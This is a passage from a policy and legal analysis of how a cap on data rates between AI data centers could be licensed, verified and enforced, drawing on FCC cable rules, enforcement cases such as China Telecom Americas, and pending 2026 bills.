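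How much a country can demand depends on its alternatives. An island with one cable can't easily refuse a second. If an EU country refuses a landing, the cable may go to its neighbor and the data may arrive by land. The United States has far more leverage because so many of the world's data centers and cloud customers are there.

The reciprocity ground doesn't fit an interconnect cap very well, though. If the United States refused to license a cable until the other country agreed to limit its own data centers' links, it would be demanding a restriction abroad, not a right to land or operate cables there. The government would probably have to rely on the act's security ground.

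### One link with two permissions

The 1884 convention on telegraph cables shows how governments can agree on landing conditions without creating a world licensing body. The parties promised that whenever they let a cable land, they would insist on proper safety measures, "both as regards the track of the cable and its dimensions". Each government then put the shared terms into its own permissions. Under an agreement on an interconnect cap, each government could likewise put a shared limit on data rates into its own permissions.

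Suppose a company wants a 400 Gbit/s link between AI data centers in two countries that have agreed on a limit of 500 Gbit/s. The procedure could work like this:

1. The company files the same declaration with both authorities. It lists the two sites, the fiber, the equipment at each end and every other external link that either site has.
2. Each authority inspects the site in its own country.
3. The authorities confirm that they hold the same declaration and exchange the results of their inspections.
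4. Each authority issues a permission that takes effect only when the other one does. Until then, the equipment stays sealed.
5. Once the link is running, each authority meters the data at its own end and sends the daily totals to the other.
6. Either authority can suspend its permission, and the operator must then switch the link off.

The authorities may not want to exchange whole declarations, which could reveal cable routes that they keep secret. Each could instead compute a cryptographic hash of its copy, a short code that changes if even one character of the text is altered. Matching hashes would prove that the company had given both governments the same declaration, but the declaration could still be false.

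Inspecting the domestic end of a link would help establish the speed of the foreign end, because both ends have to run at the same rate. A receiver can't read a signal that arrives faster than it was built to handle. If an inspector finds one 400 Gbit/s transceiver at home, the foreign transceiver can't be sending more than that over this link. A secret upgrade would need new equipment in both countries, so the company would have to deceive inspectors in both.

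The authorities could also compare traffic figures, since the data one side sends should match what the other receives. Small differences wouldn't matter much. A 1% difference on a full day's traffic at 400 Gbit/s is about 43 terabytes, or 32 sets of gradients in the DeepSeek-R1 example, while training with one exchange every 10 seconds would need 8,640 sets a day. The authorities would have to control the meters themselves, because the same company may own both ends.

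Some facts about the foreign site would still be out of reach:

| What an authority wants to know | Can it find out at its own end? |
|---|---|
| How fast the link can run | Yes, from the equipment |
| How much data crosses the link | Yes, from its meter |
| Whether the foreign site is an AI data center | No |
| Whether the data continues to another site | No |
| Whether the foreign site has other links | No |

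For the last three, each authority depends on the other's inspections, unless the agreement allows joint visits.

A bigger weakness is that the governments at both ends may want the faster link. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap link speeds, and an American company connects data centers in Virginia and Britain. Neither end has a Chinese authority. If the American and British governments both chose to overlook an upgrade, their figures would still match, and China would wrongly believe the link complied. China could do the same with a friendly neighbor.

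Requiring permission from both governments therefore works best when they distrust each other, but such governments are also the least likely to let their companies build a link. The FCC already presumes against approving new cables to China. For links between allies, the other side would need its own inspectors at one or both ends, or an international body like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The national permissions would still be useful because those inspectors would have a declaration to check and an authority that could shut the link down.

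### Land borders

On land, each state has full control up to its border, and freedom of the seas does not apply. But fiber can cross at many points, along roads, railways, pipelines and power lines, and the distances are often short enough for efficient training. Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, for example, both have large data centers, and only a narrow strait separates them. A signal crosses 30 kilometers of fiber in about 0.15 milliseconds, so delay would barely slow an exchange of gradients, and a cap would have to provide nearly all of the limit on training across the strait.

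The authorities at each end of a link between countries could compare the permissions they had issued if both required permission for private links, but many don't. A company that runs its own fiber overland from New York State to Quebec needs neither a U.S. cable landing license nor authority under section 214 of the Communications Act. Canada could inspect the link under its own law, but it would have no American permission to compare with what it found.

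The EU's telecom code generally lets companies provide networks under a general authorization, so a member state can ask for a notification but usually can't make a company wait for individual approval. Member states keep their powers over national security, but a cap on every large link between two of them, such as France and Germany, would probably require a change in EU law. If that change were made, the EU might do better to treat its members as a single territory, with one register and one limit for each site, than to have 27 national authorities work in pairs.

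Russia already requires owners to declare lines that cross its land borders, and China restricts what its companies may connect with private lines abroad. Those rules could supply one half of a matched declaration, but the country at the other end of the line would still have to create the other half.

### Cables through third countries

A cable often passes through waters that belong to neither of the countries it connects. A third state may not impede the cable in its exclusive economic zone, but it can set its own conditions in its territorial sea, which in effect adds a third permission. UNCLOS gives more protection to some existing cables by requiring an archipelagic state, such as Indonesia, to respect other states' cables that already cross its waters without landing, and to allow their maintenance and replacement.

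None of this affects the two authorities' measurements as long as the light travels straight through, because amplifiers along the way strengthen the signal without changing its bit rate. A problem arises when a cable lands in a third country and equipment there converts the light into electrical signals. Many cables between Europe and Asia cross Egypt by land, and the Submarine Cable Infrastructures Expert Group reports that 90% of traffic between the two continents passes through the Red Sea. If a site in Europe sends 4,000 terabytes through such a stop and a site in Asia receives 2,500, the two authorities would know that 1,500 terabytes were missing but not whether they had gone to a data center in between.

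The authorities at each end could ask the transit country for a third declaration. If it refused, they could approve only links that cross it on a dedicated wavelength, without conversion.

Companies could also use third countries to get around the limit. Suppose countries A and B allow at most 500 Gbit/s between any two AI data centers, and countries C and D haven't joined the agreement. A company could run a direct link from A to B and two more through sites in C and D, each at 500 Gbit/s. Together, the three links would carry 1.5 Tbit/s, more than the 1.07 Tbit/s that two training sites need in the DeepSeek-R1 example.

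If A and B instead capped each site's total external capacity at 500 Gbit/s, the detours would add no capacity, and neither government would need help from C or D. Text for users would still fit easily, but backups and copies of models would have to share the rest, so companies would have a reason to ask for exemptions. Each exemption would need approval from both authorities, because extra capacity that one allowed for backups could carry gradients to a site in the other's country.

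## Enforcement and its record

If two countries agreed on an interconnect cap, each would depend on how well the other enforced its own permissions. The United States has detailed rules for cables and carriers, but for years its agencies rarely checked whether companies obeyed them. The agencies have become more active since about 2020. The FCC has revoked the authority of several Chinese carriers and penalized a number of cable owners, though the cases took months or years and most of the payments were very small.

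### Four site visits in more than ten years

In June 2020 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on how the government had supervised the American subsidiaries of three Chinese state-owned carriers. Two of the subsidiaries had made written security promises to Team Telecom, China Telecom Americas in 2007 and ComNet in 2009. By the time of the report, more than ten years later, Team Telecom had visited each of them twice. The third, China Unicom Americas, had held its authority to operate since 2002 without making any such promises, so Team Telecom had none to check.

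China Telecom Americas received only two visits between 2007 and 2020. If they had come at random times, a three-month breach would have had about a 4% chance of coinciding with one.

The agencies also asked questions by letter and in meetings, though an agency that relies on letters has only the company's own account. According to the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), China Telecom Americas counted at least 90 such contacts since 2016, but said the agencies first asked about its cybersecurity in April 2018, almost 11 years after it made its promises.

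The subcommittee put much of the blame on Team Telecom's informal status, since the group had no statutory authority and few staff. President Trump's executive order had made the group a formal committee two months before the report came out, and the FCC wrote the review procedure into its rules later in 2020. Neither change set a minimum number of site visits, and the committee doesn't appear to publish how many it now makes.

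### How China Telecom Americas lost its authority

China Telecom Americas is a Delaware company that the Chinese government ultimately owns. It leased lines from other carriers, added its own switching and routing equipment, and sold phone and data services. Its international authority under section 214 depended on five promises in a 2007 letter. The company had to:

- make American customers' records available in the United States when the authorities lawfully demanded them;
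- take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorized access to those records and to communications;
- get American approval before giving records to a foreign government;
- keep a contact in the United States to handle wiretap orders and similar demands;
- notify the agencies of material changes and of certain filings with the FCC.

The FCC found that the company had willfully broken two of these promises, to protect records and to notify the agencies. The FCC redacted much of the evidence from the public version of its order. In January 2016 the company told the agencies that it had temporarily stored American records abroad at times in 2013 and 2014, and had kept them in California since. But according to a passage the FCC quotes from the Senate report, the company later acknowledged that in 2015 it had begun moving new customers' information onto a web platform in China. The company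 argued that the agencies were confusing where it stored records with who could access them. The FCC rejected that distinction and concluded that the company had not been truthful.

A second dispute concerned the company's cybersecurity policies, which the agencies requested in June 2018. They sent repeated reminders and received a policy in December. The company said that the original request had set no deadline and that its 2007 letter didn't require a formal policy. It had not offered that explanation during the six months of reminders, and this lack of openness troubled the FCC more than the delay.

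Both disputes depended on what the company knew and chose to disclose. A breach of an interconnect cap should be easier to prove, because an inspector can check the equipment.

The FCC acted on two separate legal grounds. It revoked the company's domestic and international authority because the Chinese government could force it to spy on, disrupt or misroute American communications, and because the company had shown itself untrustworthy. It also terminated the international authority for breach of the 2007 promises. An authority enforcing a cap would prefer the second ground, since it would only have to prove that a company had broken a condition. But the FCC used both grounds in one proceeding, so nobody knows how quickly it could have acted on the breach alone.

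| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 13, 2018 | Agencies request the cybersecurity policies |
| April 9, 2020 | Agencies advise the FCC to revoke the company's international authority |
| April 24, 2020 | FCC staff order the company to explain why the agency shouldn't start a revocation proceeding |
| June 8, 2020 | Company responds |
| December 10, 2020 | FCC opens the proceeding |
| March 1, 2021 | Company files its reply |
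| October 26, 2021 | FCC votes to revoke |
| January 3, 2022 | Deadline to stop the services |
| December 20, 2022 | Appeals court upholds the decision |

The shutdown deadline came nearly 21 months after the agencies' recommendation and more than three and a half years after the request for the cybersecurity policies. The company could keep selling its services the whole time, even though the agencies had called the risk "substantial and unacceptable".

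The FCC decided the case on written submissions and refused the company a hearing before a judge. The company challenged that refusal in a federal appeals court, but the case continued. It then challenged the revocation itself in a second appeals court, in Washington, D.C., which ruled for the FCC in December 2022. The court held that the unclassified evidence was enough to support the decision and that the written procedure had been fair. By then the revocation had been in effect for almost a year, because an appeal doesn't automatically suspend an FCC order.

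### What kept running

Shortly before the deadline, China Telecom Americas told the FCC that it would continue services it regarded as private carriage, which the order didn't cover, according to Tech Newsday's *China Telecom To Continue Services After FCC Revokes Authorization* (2021). The company claimed that its only common carrier business was reselling mobile phone service, but the FCC's order had also listed private leased circuits, Ethernet lines and virtual private networks among the services that appeared to need section 214 authority.

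FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel (2021) answered on December 30, four days before the deadline. She wrote that she expected full compliance and that FCC staff would "pursue all available remedies" to get it, but she didn't settle which services the company had to stop.

The FCC had even less authority over other parts of the business. The company had told the FCC in 2020 that its data centers, cloud computing, equipment leasing and several other services weren't telecommunications. The revocation left these services in place, along with the company's equipment at internet exchange points.

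A House committee examined the results of the FCC's decisions after Chinese hackers broke into at least nine American telecom companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. It subpoenaed three Chinese carriers and concluded that they had remained deeply embedded in the American internet, The Record reports. The decisions had limited what the carriers could sell, but had not required them to remove equipment or end their business with other telecom and technology firms. The FCC is trying to close this gap with its April 2026 proposal on interconnection.

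A cap would fail in the same way if its only sanction were the loss of a carrier's authority, because the equipment and fiber would still be there. An enforcement order would have to name the link and require the operator to disconnect it.

### How much companies have paid

AmeriCan-1 is a cable between Seattle and Vancouver with four equal owners: Zayo, Ledcor, Rogers and Marine Cable. Their 25-year license expired on December 19, 2024, and none had applied to renew it. They kept the cable running and asked for temporary permission on May 6, 2025. The FCC (2026) says it granted that permission on June 4. Under the settlement in the FCC's *Order* (2026) of August 31, the four companies split a payment of $45,000, or $11,250 each. The total comes to about $270 for each day the cable ran without permission.

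This is typical of recent penalties for breaking the cable rules.

| Settlement | Breach | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Two América Móvil companies connected two foreign landing stations without permission | $2 million, split equally |
| August 2025 | GCI, an Alaskan carrier, failed to renew a license | $10,000 |
| February 2026 | A landing site operator transferred control of its license without proper notice | $40,000 |
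| August 2026 | Four owners failed to renew a license | $45,000, split equally |

The two middle cases come from Broadband Breakfast's *GCI Pays Small Fee to Settle with FCC* (2025) and Cole's *Cable Landing Co. Cuts $40K Deal To End FCC License Probe* (2026). The América Móvil settlements appear to be the largest for a breach of the cable rules. When the FCC (2024) announced them, it said they were "significantly larger" than earlier ones because data security had become more important to national security.

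Even $2 million is small compared with the price of a long cable. The three projects that Analysys Mason counted as wholly or partly abandoned cost their backers an average of roughly $170 million to $330 million each, so the América Móvil payments would be around 1% of that. AmeriCan-1 is far shorter and must have cost much less, but even if it cost only $10 million, $45,000 would be less than half a percent of the total.

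Penalties can be larger under other security agreements. In August 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaching an agreement it signed to merge with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly. The penalty was 30 times the América Móvil total and is probably a better guide to what the government could demand for breaking a negotiated security condition. The FCC has also begun to penalize breaches of Team Telecom's mitigation agreements. *FCC Enforces Team Telecom Mitigation Commitments Against Marlink* (Hickey, 2026) describes a recent settlement with Marlink, a satellite communications company.

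Light penalties for late renewals can be justified. A company that forgets a date does little harm, and the AmeriCan-1 owners requested permission on their own initiative. A heavy penalty might discourage the next company from reporting its lapse. The América Móvil breach was more serious because the companies skipped a security review, although they too called it inadvertent and eventually applied. None of these cases involved a company that deliberately broke the rules for a large commercial gain, which is what an authority enforcing a cap would have to deter.

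### The tools added in 2025 and 2026

Under its *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, which rewrote the cable rules in August 2025, the FCC presumes that an applicant is unfit to hold a cable license if it has materially violated the Cable Landing License Act in the past 20 years and the violation meets one of several further tests. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal rules, one test is met if the company lost a license because of the violation, and another if it never remedied the violation through a proceeding that ended in a settlement or compliance plan.

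The second test gives companies a strong reason to settle and accept monitoring. It also weakens deterrence, because a company could break a rule, pay a modest sum, promise to improve and still apply for its next cable.

The June 2026 order extends a similar character test to owners of terminal equipment. According to Greenberg Traurig, a company can't hold the blanket license for SLTE if it has materially failed to comply with the terms of a cable landing license or made materially false statements to a government agency about national security. If a cable landing license included an interconnect cap, a company that broke the cap could lose the right to light fiber on any submarine cable to the United States. For a large cloud company, that would be a far heavier penalty than any fine the FCC has imposed on a cable owner.

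The 2025 order also sets out a written process for revoking cable licenses. The 1921 Act requires notice and a hearing, and a hearing on paper is quicker than one with witnesses. The China Telecom ruling makes it more likely that a court would accept a paper hearing, although that case concerned a different statute. A separate process lets the FCC cancel the licenses of companies that are insolvent or no longer exist. A similar process would help keep a register of data center links up to date.

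So far, the FCC has required regular compliance reports mostly through settlements. Zayo, for example, must report to the FCC after 120 days and then after one, two and three years. A compliance officer must certify each report under penalty of perjury, and the company must disclose any new breach within 15 days of discovering it. The 2026 order would extend continuing checks to companies that have broken no rules, but only if they use the fast track for new cables. Greenberg Traurig mentions "ongoing monitoring" after the FCC grants a license but does not say who would carry it out. For enforcing a cap on links between AI data centers, an outside auditor who could inspect the equipment would be much more useful than another certificate from the company.

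| Tool | Adopted | In force by late September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification of cable applicants for past violations | August 2025 | Yes |
| Written process for revoking a cable license | August 2025 | Yes |
| Process for canceling the licenses of defunct companies | August 2025 | Yes |
| Character test for SLTE owners | June 2026 | No |
| Yearly reports on SLTE with foreign adversary ties | June 2026 | No |
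| Continuing checks on fast-track cables | June 2026 | No |

The tools that would matter most to a cap are among those not yet in force. These tools would matter most because they either apply to the companies that control a link's capacity or provide for checks after a license is granted.

### Detecting and stopping a faster link

The América Móvil companies started building a landing station in Colombia in March 2020 and opened it in September 2021, according to the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2024). They applied for permission in April 2023, and the FCC sent its first formal inquiry four months later. Although a landing station is hard to hide, the FCC may therefore not have known about this one until the companies applied, three years after construction began.

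A company might be able to break an interconnect cap just by plugging a second 400 Gbit/s unit into fiber it already uses. That could take an afternoon and require no construction or new lease. The regulator would be unlikely to catch the work in progress, so it would need a meter or seal in place beforehand.

The delays in these cases would all have been too long for a cap:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
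| AmeriCan-1: from the license's expiry to the request for temporary permission | 138 days |
| América Móvil: from the Colombian station's opening to the application | 561 days |
| China Telecom Americas: from the agencies' recommendation to the shutdown deadline | 634 days |

A three-month training run could have finished in any of these periods. In the last period, a company could have completed almost seven consecutive runs. Revocation might then punish the company, but the company would already have the trained model.

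The authority would therefore need the power to shut off the excess capacity first and hear the company's objections afterwards. The 1921 Act is a partial model, since it lets the government ask a federal court to order an unlicensed cable to stop operating. But a company that exceeded a cap would usually have a license, and even an urgent lawsuit takes time. Google accepted a duty to interrupt traffic on its Pacific Light fiber within 24 hours of notice, which is closer to what a cap would require.

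An authority with a power that fast would sometimes use it by mistake, perhaps because a meter was faulty or a backup link had taken over after an outage. It could reduce the damage by ordering the operator to switch off only the capacity above the limit, so that permitted traffic continued, and could then hold a written hearing within days. A court would probably accept this more readily than a complete shutdown without a hearing.

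Penalties would have to reflect what the company stood to gain. If two sites each had 100,000 chips, and each chip rented for $2 an hour, a three-month training run using both sites would cost about $860 million in chip rental. A $2 million penalty would equal five hours of rental, and a company might treat it as a cost of training. Even T-Mobile's $60 million penalty would equal only 7% of the rental cost.

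Revoking a license would be a harsher penalty, but the FCC might hesitate to do it. The Chinese carriers that lost their authority had small American businesses and few political defenders. Google and Microsoft carry data for millions of American customers, so revoking their cable licenses would disrupt those customers too. A large fine for each day of excess capacity would be a more credible threat, especially if the regulator could also reduce the link's capacity to the legal limit.

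## Applying these tools to a link between AI data centers

Suppose the United States capped the combined capacity of all links between any two AI data centers at 500 Gbit/s. This interconnect cap would count all installed terminal equipment that is not under an inspector's seal. On a cable to Europe, the FCC could try to impose much of this by changing its own rules, though a court might strike the changes down. On a private fiber between two American sites, the government would need a new law at almost every step.

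The 500 Gbit/s figure is invented, but the DeepSeek-R1 example gives a reason for it. In that example, each of two sites takes 10 seconds to process its share of a training step and must send the other site 10.7 terabits, which takes 21.5 seconds at 500 Gbit/s. Even if the sites could compute and send at the same time, they would need 21.5 seconds to finish both shares. One site could finish both alone in 20 seconds, so the second site would add nothing. The break-even rate is 10.7 terabits in 20 seconds, or about 537 Gbit/s. A company that compressed its gradients or exchanged them less often could still gain from a second site, so a real cap might have to be much lower.

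Each step in the two examples below is labeled "present law," "rule change" or "new statute." "Present law" includes rules that the FCC has adopted but not yet put into force. "Rule change" means that an agency could plausibly take the step under an existing statute. Nobody has tried to impose such a cap, so these labels are inferences.

### A private fiber between two campuses

Company A has AI campuses in Texas and Oklahoma, 500 kilometers apart by fiber. It leases a dark fiber pair from a carrier for 400 kilometers of the route and lays the rest itself. A signal takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel between the campuses. The company wants to run 16 channels of 400 Gbit/s each, but under the cap it may run only one.

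Today the company needs permits to dig and a contract with the carrier, and no public authority would ask about the data rate. The FCC could try to regulate the carrier, because section 214(c) of the Communications Act lets it attach "such terms and conditions as in its judgment" public convenience and necessity require. A rule change might forbid carriers from leasing fiber to an AI data center unless the contract limits the equipment used on that fiber.

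The carrier could answer that an individually negotiated lease is private carriage, which section 214 doesn't cover. It might also cite a 1996 law, which the FCC quotes in its April 2026 notice. That law requires the agency to exempt common carriers from section 214 for "the extension of any line", and a short spur from an existing network to a campus closely resembles an extension. No carrier is involved in the 100 kilometers that Company A lays itself. Only a new statute could require the company to ask permission before it attaches equipment.

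The company would next have to declare both campuses, every link between them and the equipment at each end. The FCC could get some of this information from the carrier, since section 211 of the Communications Act lets it require carriers to file their contracts. The lease would show the customer and the route but not the link's speed.

The government once came close to demanding such a declaration from AI companies themselves. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large computing clusters, which it defined partly by a network speed of more than 100 Gbit/s within one data center. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order might cover links between data centers without a new statute, if the Act's information-gathering power, which Congress has to renew periodically, is in force. The government would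 get a list of links but no power to limit them.

Before the link starts, an inspector would visit both campuses, record the model and serial number of each terminal unit, and seal the spare. Operators can switch many modern units between speeds in software, so the inspector should count the highest speed each unit supports. A meter on each campus's external connection would then report the total daily traffic and the peak rate. These steps require a new statute because the inspector would enter private property and attach a device to a private network.

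Suppose that six weeks later the meters record a peak of 700 Gbit/s because somebody has broken the seal and switched on the spare unit. The authority orders Company A to switch off the spare within 24 hours, leaves the other unit running and holds a hearing that week. No agency could give that order today. The President could close the link during a war or a threat of war, but a training run is unlikely to count as either.

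A breach costs Company A nothing under present law, because it breaks no rule. A new statute could base the fine on the value of the computing. If each campus has 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, the computing at the two campuses is worth $9.6 million a day. A fine of that size for each day of excess capacity would deter the company only if it expected to be caught every time. If it expected the authority to catch one breach in three, the fine would have to be about $29 million a day.

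### A share of a transatlantic cable

Company B has an AI data center in Virginia, Company C has one in Britain, and they want to train a model together. They buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU) on a cable that other companies own. The IRU covers part of the spectrum on one fiber pair, enough for about 5 Tbit/s. Each company puts its own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) inside its data center, so the licensed cable system runs from one data center to the other.

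The cable's owners already have a license, and Company B would get one automatically when the FCC's SLTE rule takes effect. Company C's equipment is outside the United States, so the FCC wouldn't license it, and Britain has no rule on its capacity. The two governments could match their permissions, but Britain would first have to create one.

If Company B hires a network firm to own and run the Virginia equipment, it's unclear who needs the license. INCOMPAS asked the FCC whether the blanket license would apply to a customer in that position. It also asked whether the duties begin when a customer signs an IRU or only when the equipment moves from testing to commercial service. A cap would need strict answers to both questions. A test can run at full speed for weeks, so the duties should begin when somebody installs the equipment.

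The cap should also bind Company B, which decides what to send, and its contractor, which can change the speed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies similarly proposed that security rules should follow "access and operational capability rather than corporate form". It wants license holders to keep records of everyone who can modify the equipment or control it remotely. Those records would also help an inspector investigate an unexplained jump in speed.

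The FCC would set the 500 Gbit/s limit through a rule change. In a notice after the June order, the FCC (2026) asked what further conditions it should place on SLTE owners, and it took comments until August 26. It would probably have to propose the capacity limit and take comments again, because courts tend to strike down a final rule that nobody could have foreseen from the proposal.

Company B would report its capacity every year under the blanket license. The foundation complains that SLTE owners don't have to update their other filings to keep their licenses. A rule change could require Company B to name both data centers, declare every other link between them and report changes in advance. It could also require inspections and a meter at the Virginia end. The FCC already discusses third-party audits of fast-track cables in its draft of the June order, so auditing terminal equipment would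 be a fairly small extension of that idea.

Reports from two companies are somewhat better evidence than a report from one, because if Company B understated its traffic, Company C would have to lie too. But both companies want the model, so the authority couldn't treat either company's report as independent confirmation of the other's.

To stop an illegal link today, the FCC would have to revoke Company B's license after notice and a hearing, with the State Department's approval. If the company carried on, the government could ask a federal court to stop it. A rule change could add a duty to reduce capacity within 24 hours, like the one Google accepted.

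The cable's owners could also disconnect Company B. INCOMPAS says some cable contracts let the owner audit a customer or suspend service if the customer breaks certain laws. It objects to making owners enforce FCC rules this way, citing a 2004 federal appeals court ruling that agencies can't hand their decisions to outsiders without authority from Congress. The objection is strong if the owner has to judge whether Company B has exceeded the cap, but much weaker if the FCC decides and the owner only carries out the order.

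Present penalties are far too small. The 1921 Act punishes anyone who knowingly lands or operates a cable without a license with a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison or both, but that doesn't cover a licensed company that runs its link too fast. For a single continuing breach, the Communications Act limits the FCC's fines to roughly $2.5 million for a common carrier and less than $200,000 for most other companies. Company B runs a private network, so the lower limit would probably apply. If the two data centers are as large as Company A's campuses, $200,000 would rent them for half an hour. Losing the license would hurt Company B much more, but the FCC would need a new statute to impose a fine as large as the company's gain from the breach.

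| Step | Company A's private fiber | Companies B and C's transatlantic link |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to attach equipment | New statute | Present law in Virginia; new law in Britain |
| Limit of 500 Gbit/s | New statute; a rule change might bind a common carrier | Rule change, with serious legal risk |
| Yearly capacity report | New statute | Present law |
| Declaration of both sites and every link | New statute, or perhaps an order under the Defense Production Act | Rule change |
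| Inspections, seals and meters | New statute | Rule change at the Virginia end |
| Order to reduce capacity within 24 hours | New statute, except in a war or threat of war | Rule change |
| Fine that matches the gain | New statute | New statute |

### Whether the 1921 Act can support a number

Several entries in the right-hand column depend on whether the Cable Landing License Act allows a capacity limit. The Act's text, as reproduced in the FCC's *Title 47--Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, offers little support for one. The President may refuse or revoke a license when "satisfied" that this will promote the country's security, but the only purpose the Act gives for attaching terms to a license is to assure fair rates and service.

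A capacity limit does little for either one. A customer who wants 5 Tbit/s but is allowed only 500 Gbit/s gets worse service. Companies B and C have their own share of the spectrum and take none from their neighbors, which undercuts the argument the FCC might make that a cap keeps AI companies from crowding out everyone else.

The FCC's better argument is that the power to refuse a license includes the power to grant it on terms that remove the reason for refusing. The FCC has relied on this argument for years, for example when it made Google's and Meta's security agreements conditions of the Pacific Light license. But those companies had agreed to the terms, so they had no reason to sue, and no court seems to have decided the question. In its draft of the June order, the FCC quotes the security and service purposes as one phrase, with an ellipsis in place of the words about granting a license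 on terms. An opponent would cite those omitted words in court.

Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a judge would not defer to the FCC's reading of the Act. An agency still has discretion where the statute grants it, and the phrase about the President being "satisfied" does so. A court would therefore probably respect the government's judgment that a particular link is dangerous. The judge would decide independently whether the Act allows security terms, because that is a question of law, although the government's long and consistent practice can still count as evidence.

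The FCC could avoid much of this problem by writing the cap as a ground for refusing a license. It already excludes some companies from the blanket license. It could also exclude any SLTE that gives two AI data centers more than 500 Gbit/s between them, and presumptively deny individual applications for such equipment. A company below the limit would keep its automatic license. The effect would be nearly the same as a cap's, but the rule would depend on the power to withhold a license, which the Act does connect to security. Nobody appears to have proposed this. The approach would be slower to apply to existing licenses, because the government must give notice and hold a hearing before it revokes one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) stressed that requirement in its comments on the FCC's first round of cable rules.

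The cap's purpose would still be a problem. The FCC has used its security power mainly against foreign governments that might spy on or disrupt communications. A cap would restrict Company B, an American company with a British partner, because of the model it might train. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. Opponents would argue that the permissible size of an AI model is such a question, and that a law about telegraph cables does not clearly authorize the FCC to decide it.

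| Power | Who it covers | What the FCC may do | Main weakness for a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 Act, refusal | Anyone who lands or operates a submarine cable | Refuse or revoke a license on security grounds | Past uses concern foreign threats |
| 1921 Act, terms | The same companies | Set terms that assure fair rates and service | No mention of security |
| Communications Act, section 214(c) | Common carriers | Set terms that it judges public convenience and necessity require | Private networks are exempt |

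Section 214(c) has the best wording for a cap, but it doesn't apply to private networks. The phrase "in its judgment" gives the FCC open-ended discretion, and the FCC cites a 1953 Supreme Court decision that gave it considerable room in deciding what the public interest requires.

The most likely outcome, again an inference, depends on how general the cap is. The FCC would have a good chance of defending a decision to refuse one fast link if it found a specific danger, such as the foreign partner being able to pass a dangerous model to a hostile government. A general limit on every AI company, meant to slow AI development, would probably fail unless Congress approved it.

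### The bills before Congress

Two 2026 bills on AI could affect links between data centers, but neither appears to let an agency set a data rate.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safety legislation. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) defines an AI data center as "a facility or connected facilities". LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 4214* (2026), explains that connected sites count only if they are under common ownership. The bill would cover sites that run AI at scale and some that exceed 20 megawatts. It would also block upgrades to existing data centers.

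Company A's two campuses could therefore count as one AI data center because of the fiber between them. Installing faster equipment on that fiber might then be an illegal upgrade, although the bill's supporters probably had buildings and power in mind. Companies B and C have different owners, so their cable wouldn't make their sites count as one data center. To cover them, a cap would need a broader definition that includes partners who train a model together.

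*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, would create a regulator and pause advanced AI development until that regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Such an agency would be well suited to administer an interconnect cap, but Congress should write the power over private links into the law. If the agency had to infer that power from a general duty to regulate AI, it would face the same trouble as the FCC.

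Both bills will expire in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, so supporters would have to introduce them again.

### Who should run the cap

The FCC knows the most about links because it licenses cables and collects capacity reports. It can already bring cases against companies that break its rules. But it doesn't know which buildings are AI data centers or how much data a training run needs. It also moves slowly, as the eleven-month wait for some of its 2025 cable rules showed.

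Regulators need a quick way to revise an interconnect cap because the right limit will change. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise AI thresholds quickly, with advice from a panel of experts. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computing thresholds without repeating the full legislative process. They discuss total computing power, but the argument applies just as well to an interconnect cap, which might have to fall as training methods improve.

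The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, has more experience with technical thresholds. It could help with the British end of the second link, perhaps by licensing chips for Company C only if the company limited its connections to other AI data centers. But export law gives it no such power over Company A, which sends nothing abroad. The bureau's job is to keep advanced technology from rivals. CoCom, which had a similar job, kept raising its limits as ordinary equipment improved, and the bureau might likewise raise an interconnect cap when it should lower it.

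A new AI agency could define an AI data center, set the number, and inspect the computers at both ends. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body has a similar job and answers to a council led by the United States and China. That body would also oversee limits on training, so it could compare a site's traffic with the work the site has declared. But a new agency would need years to hire staff and would have to learn about fiber networks from scratch.

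Dividing the work between the AI agency and the FCC seems best. The AI agency would decide which sites count and how much capacity they may have, and the FCC would keep the register, license the equipment and order operators to reduce capacity. The 2004 ruling that INCOMPAS cites leaves room for this because, as INCOMPAS notes, the court distinguished an improper handover of power from a license that depends on another agency's approval. The FCC already works this way with the State Department on submarine cables. Congress would have to extend the FCC's authority to private fiber on land, but it wouldn't have to create a second telecom regulator.

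### Objections and replies

Telecom companies would say that the FCC exists to expand capacity, and they could quote several FCC documents in support. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) places the June order within an agenda of "accelerating the buildout of secure, next-gen infrastructure". The FCC's press release (2026) also presents faster cable deployment as a main aim, and the draft order calls submarine cables critical infrastructure for AI and promises to support American leadership in AI.

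But telecom law has always been used to restrict connections as well as expand them. The 1921 Act grew out of refusals to let cables land, and four of the six fiber pairs on the main Pacific Light cable are idle because security agencies objected to their destination. The objection that telecom law is meant for expansion is stronger as an argument about institutions. An agency that has just promised more bandwidth for AI would have to explain to a court why it now wanted less, and its staff might enforce the limit halfheartedly. That is a good reason for Congress to set the policy and have another agency choose the bandwidth limit.

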